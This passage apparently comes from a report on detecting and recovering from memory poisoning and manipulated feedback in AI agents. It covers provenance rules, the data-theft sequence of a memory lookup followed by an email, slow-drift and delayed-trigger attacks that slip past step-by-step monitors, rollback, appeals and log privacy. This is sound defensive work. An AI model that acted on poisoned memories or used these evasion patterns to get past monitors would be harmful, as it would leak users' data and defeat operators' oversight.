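Louck's design labels each entry on arrival by the channel it came through. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, however often the agent rewords it. Before acting on untrusted information, the agent needs support from two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval for that specific action. A computer-checked proof on a small model of the system shows that these rules block all three forms of laundering.

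The design allowed every legitimate action that had the required support from two independent sources. Other actions need the user's confirmation, which could become tiresome if such support is rare. The protection can also fail if an attacker controls both sources, and 67% of attacks succeeded in a test of this.

The design controls an assistant's actions but not its answers, so the assistant could still give the wrong number of playlists or recommend the wrong supplier. It also assumes that the system identifies each channel correctly, but the system could mislabel a company's "Summarize with AI" prompt as coming from the user.

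### Changes in behaviour

If a false entry gets through, the agent's actions may reveal it. In one type of agent, stealing data through a poisoned memory requires the agent to look up a fact in memory and then send an email. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) reports that this sequence was rare in sessions without data theft. The signal depends on the agent making a visible lookup, so it would disappear in a system like HERMES that loads memory automatically. An office assistant that regularly looks up colleagues' addresses would also cause many false alarms.

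Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss gradual changes. In Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes research with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated sequences of agent behaviour under four types of attack. Slow drift and attacks that wait for a trigger could pass checks on individual steps and become apparent only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect, so an alarm that resets when behaviour improves could miss them. These findings support checking whole sequences, but the article gives no detection rates to show how well that works.

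A fixed baseline can reveal slow drift, as it can with small declines between successive model versions. If an attacker gets an agent to raise a $50 refund limit by 5% a week, a check for weekly changes above 10% will miss it, but a check for changes above 10% from the original $50 will catch it after two weeks.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in a similar way, giving agents the same test tasks as their memories grow. It also introduces a check on retrieved memories that caught 97.0% and 98.4% of previously unseen risky cases. These recall figures don't show how many harmless retrievals the check would flag, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare.

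After noticing a change in behaviour, an operator has to find the entry responsible. The direct method is to remove one loaded entry, run the task again and see whether the behaviour returns to normal. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that this takes a separate run for every entry, so an agent that loaded 15 entries would need 15 runs. The method can also fail when several false entries support each other. If three of them give the same wrong number of playlists, removing any one may change nothing. Removing groups of similar entries together would help, but it could take even more runs.

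### Quarantine, deletion and earlier versions

Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by severity, tracing each incident to its cause, and then containing it, for example by disabling a tool or restoring an earlier model. A company that uses another firm's model may be unable to complete the trace because it can't see how the model works or what changed inside it.

Quarantine is a sensible first step for a suspicious memory. The system stops loading the entry but keeps it as evidence, and can restore it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. *SuperLocalMemory* records which agent wrote each entry, through which channel, and who changed it later, so an operator can quarantine everything from one source at once.

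Deletion is harder to get right because summaries and rules based on a false entry may remain after the entry is gone. Karunanidhi could restore his test memory to its exact original state because he had recorded the identifier of every false entry he added, but an operator dealing with a real attack doesn't have that list.

Returning to an earlier version avoids having to find every false entry, but it also removes legitimate ones saved since then. If a team's agent saves 40 useful entries a day and the attack began 30 days ago, the team loses 1,200 of them. The operator could quarantine the newer entries, check them, and restore them in batches. If the model was retrained on manipulated feedback, the operator also has to remove that feedback from the training data, or the next version may learn the same behaviour again.

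### Appeals for wrongly flagged users

In the example of rare attackers, the 9,999 honest users who were wrongly flagged need a way to get the mistake corrected. If each review took ten minutes, checking all 10,094 flagged accounts would take 42 people a 40-hour week. The operator could reduce both the harm and the workload by giving flagged users' feedback less weight but letting them keep using the product, and suspending accounts only after a person has reviewed them.

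Users can appeal a finding of manipulation only if they know about it. A notice could identify the disputed ratings or memory entries without explaining the exact pattern that triggered the alarm, since that explanation would help attackers avoid detection. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should handle the appeal. If it succeeds, the operator should restore the user's past feedback as well as their account, since the next model would otherwise be trained without that feedback.

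Appeals also help to measure a detector's mistakes, but most wrongly flagged users may not appeal. If only 5% of about 10,000 wrongly flagged users appealed and all of them won, the operator would see about 500 errors and underestimate the detector's false positive rate by a factor of 20.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Detection requires records of what people say, how they vote and where they connect from, and those records can leak. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's full card number in plain text. They recommend masking sensitive details before storing logs and tracking who reads the logs.

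Delayed attacks give operators a reason to keep logs longer. If an operator deletes everything after 30 days, it may be unable to trace a false memory that first causes harm after 90 days. One compromise is to delete the full conversation but keep a short provenance record for as long as the memory exists. *SuperLocalMemory* does something similar. It moves detailed event records through stages of up to 30 days and stores each memory's history with the memory.

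An operator can also store a hash, a short code computed from the text, in place of the text itself. Investigators can then check whether a particular document or entry was the one saved. Hashing gives little protection to short entries such as phone numbers, because someone with access to the log could hash every possible number and look for a match.

Users may also ask an operator to delete their data. *SuperLocalMemory* keeps what it learns about a user's behaviour in a separate database, which the user can erase without losing the saved memories. On a shared service, an attacker could request deletion to destroy evidence. The operator would then have to decide which records it needs for an investigation and how long it can justify keeping them.
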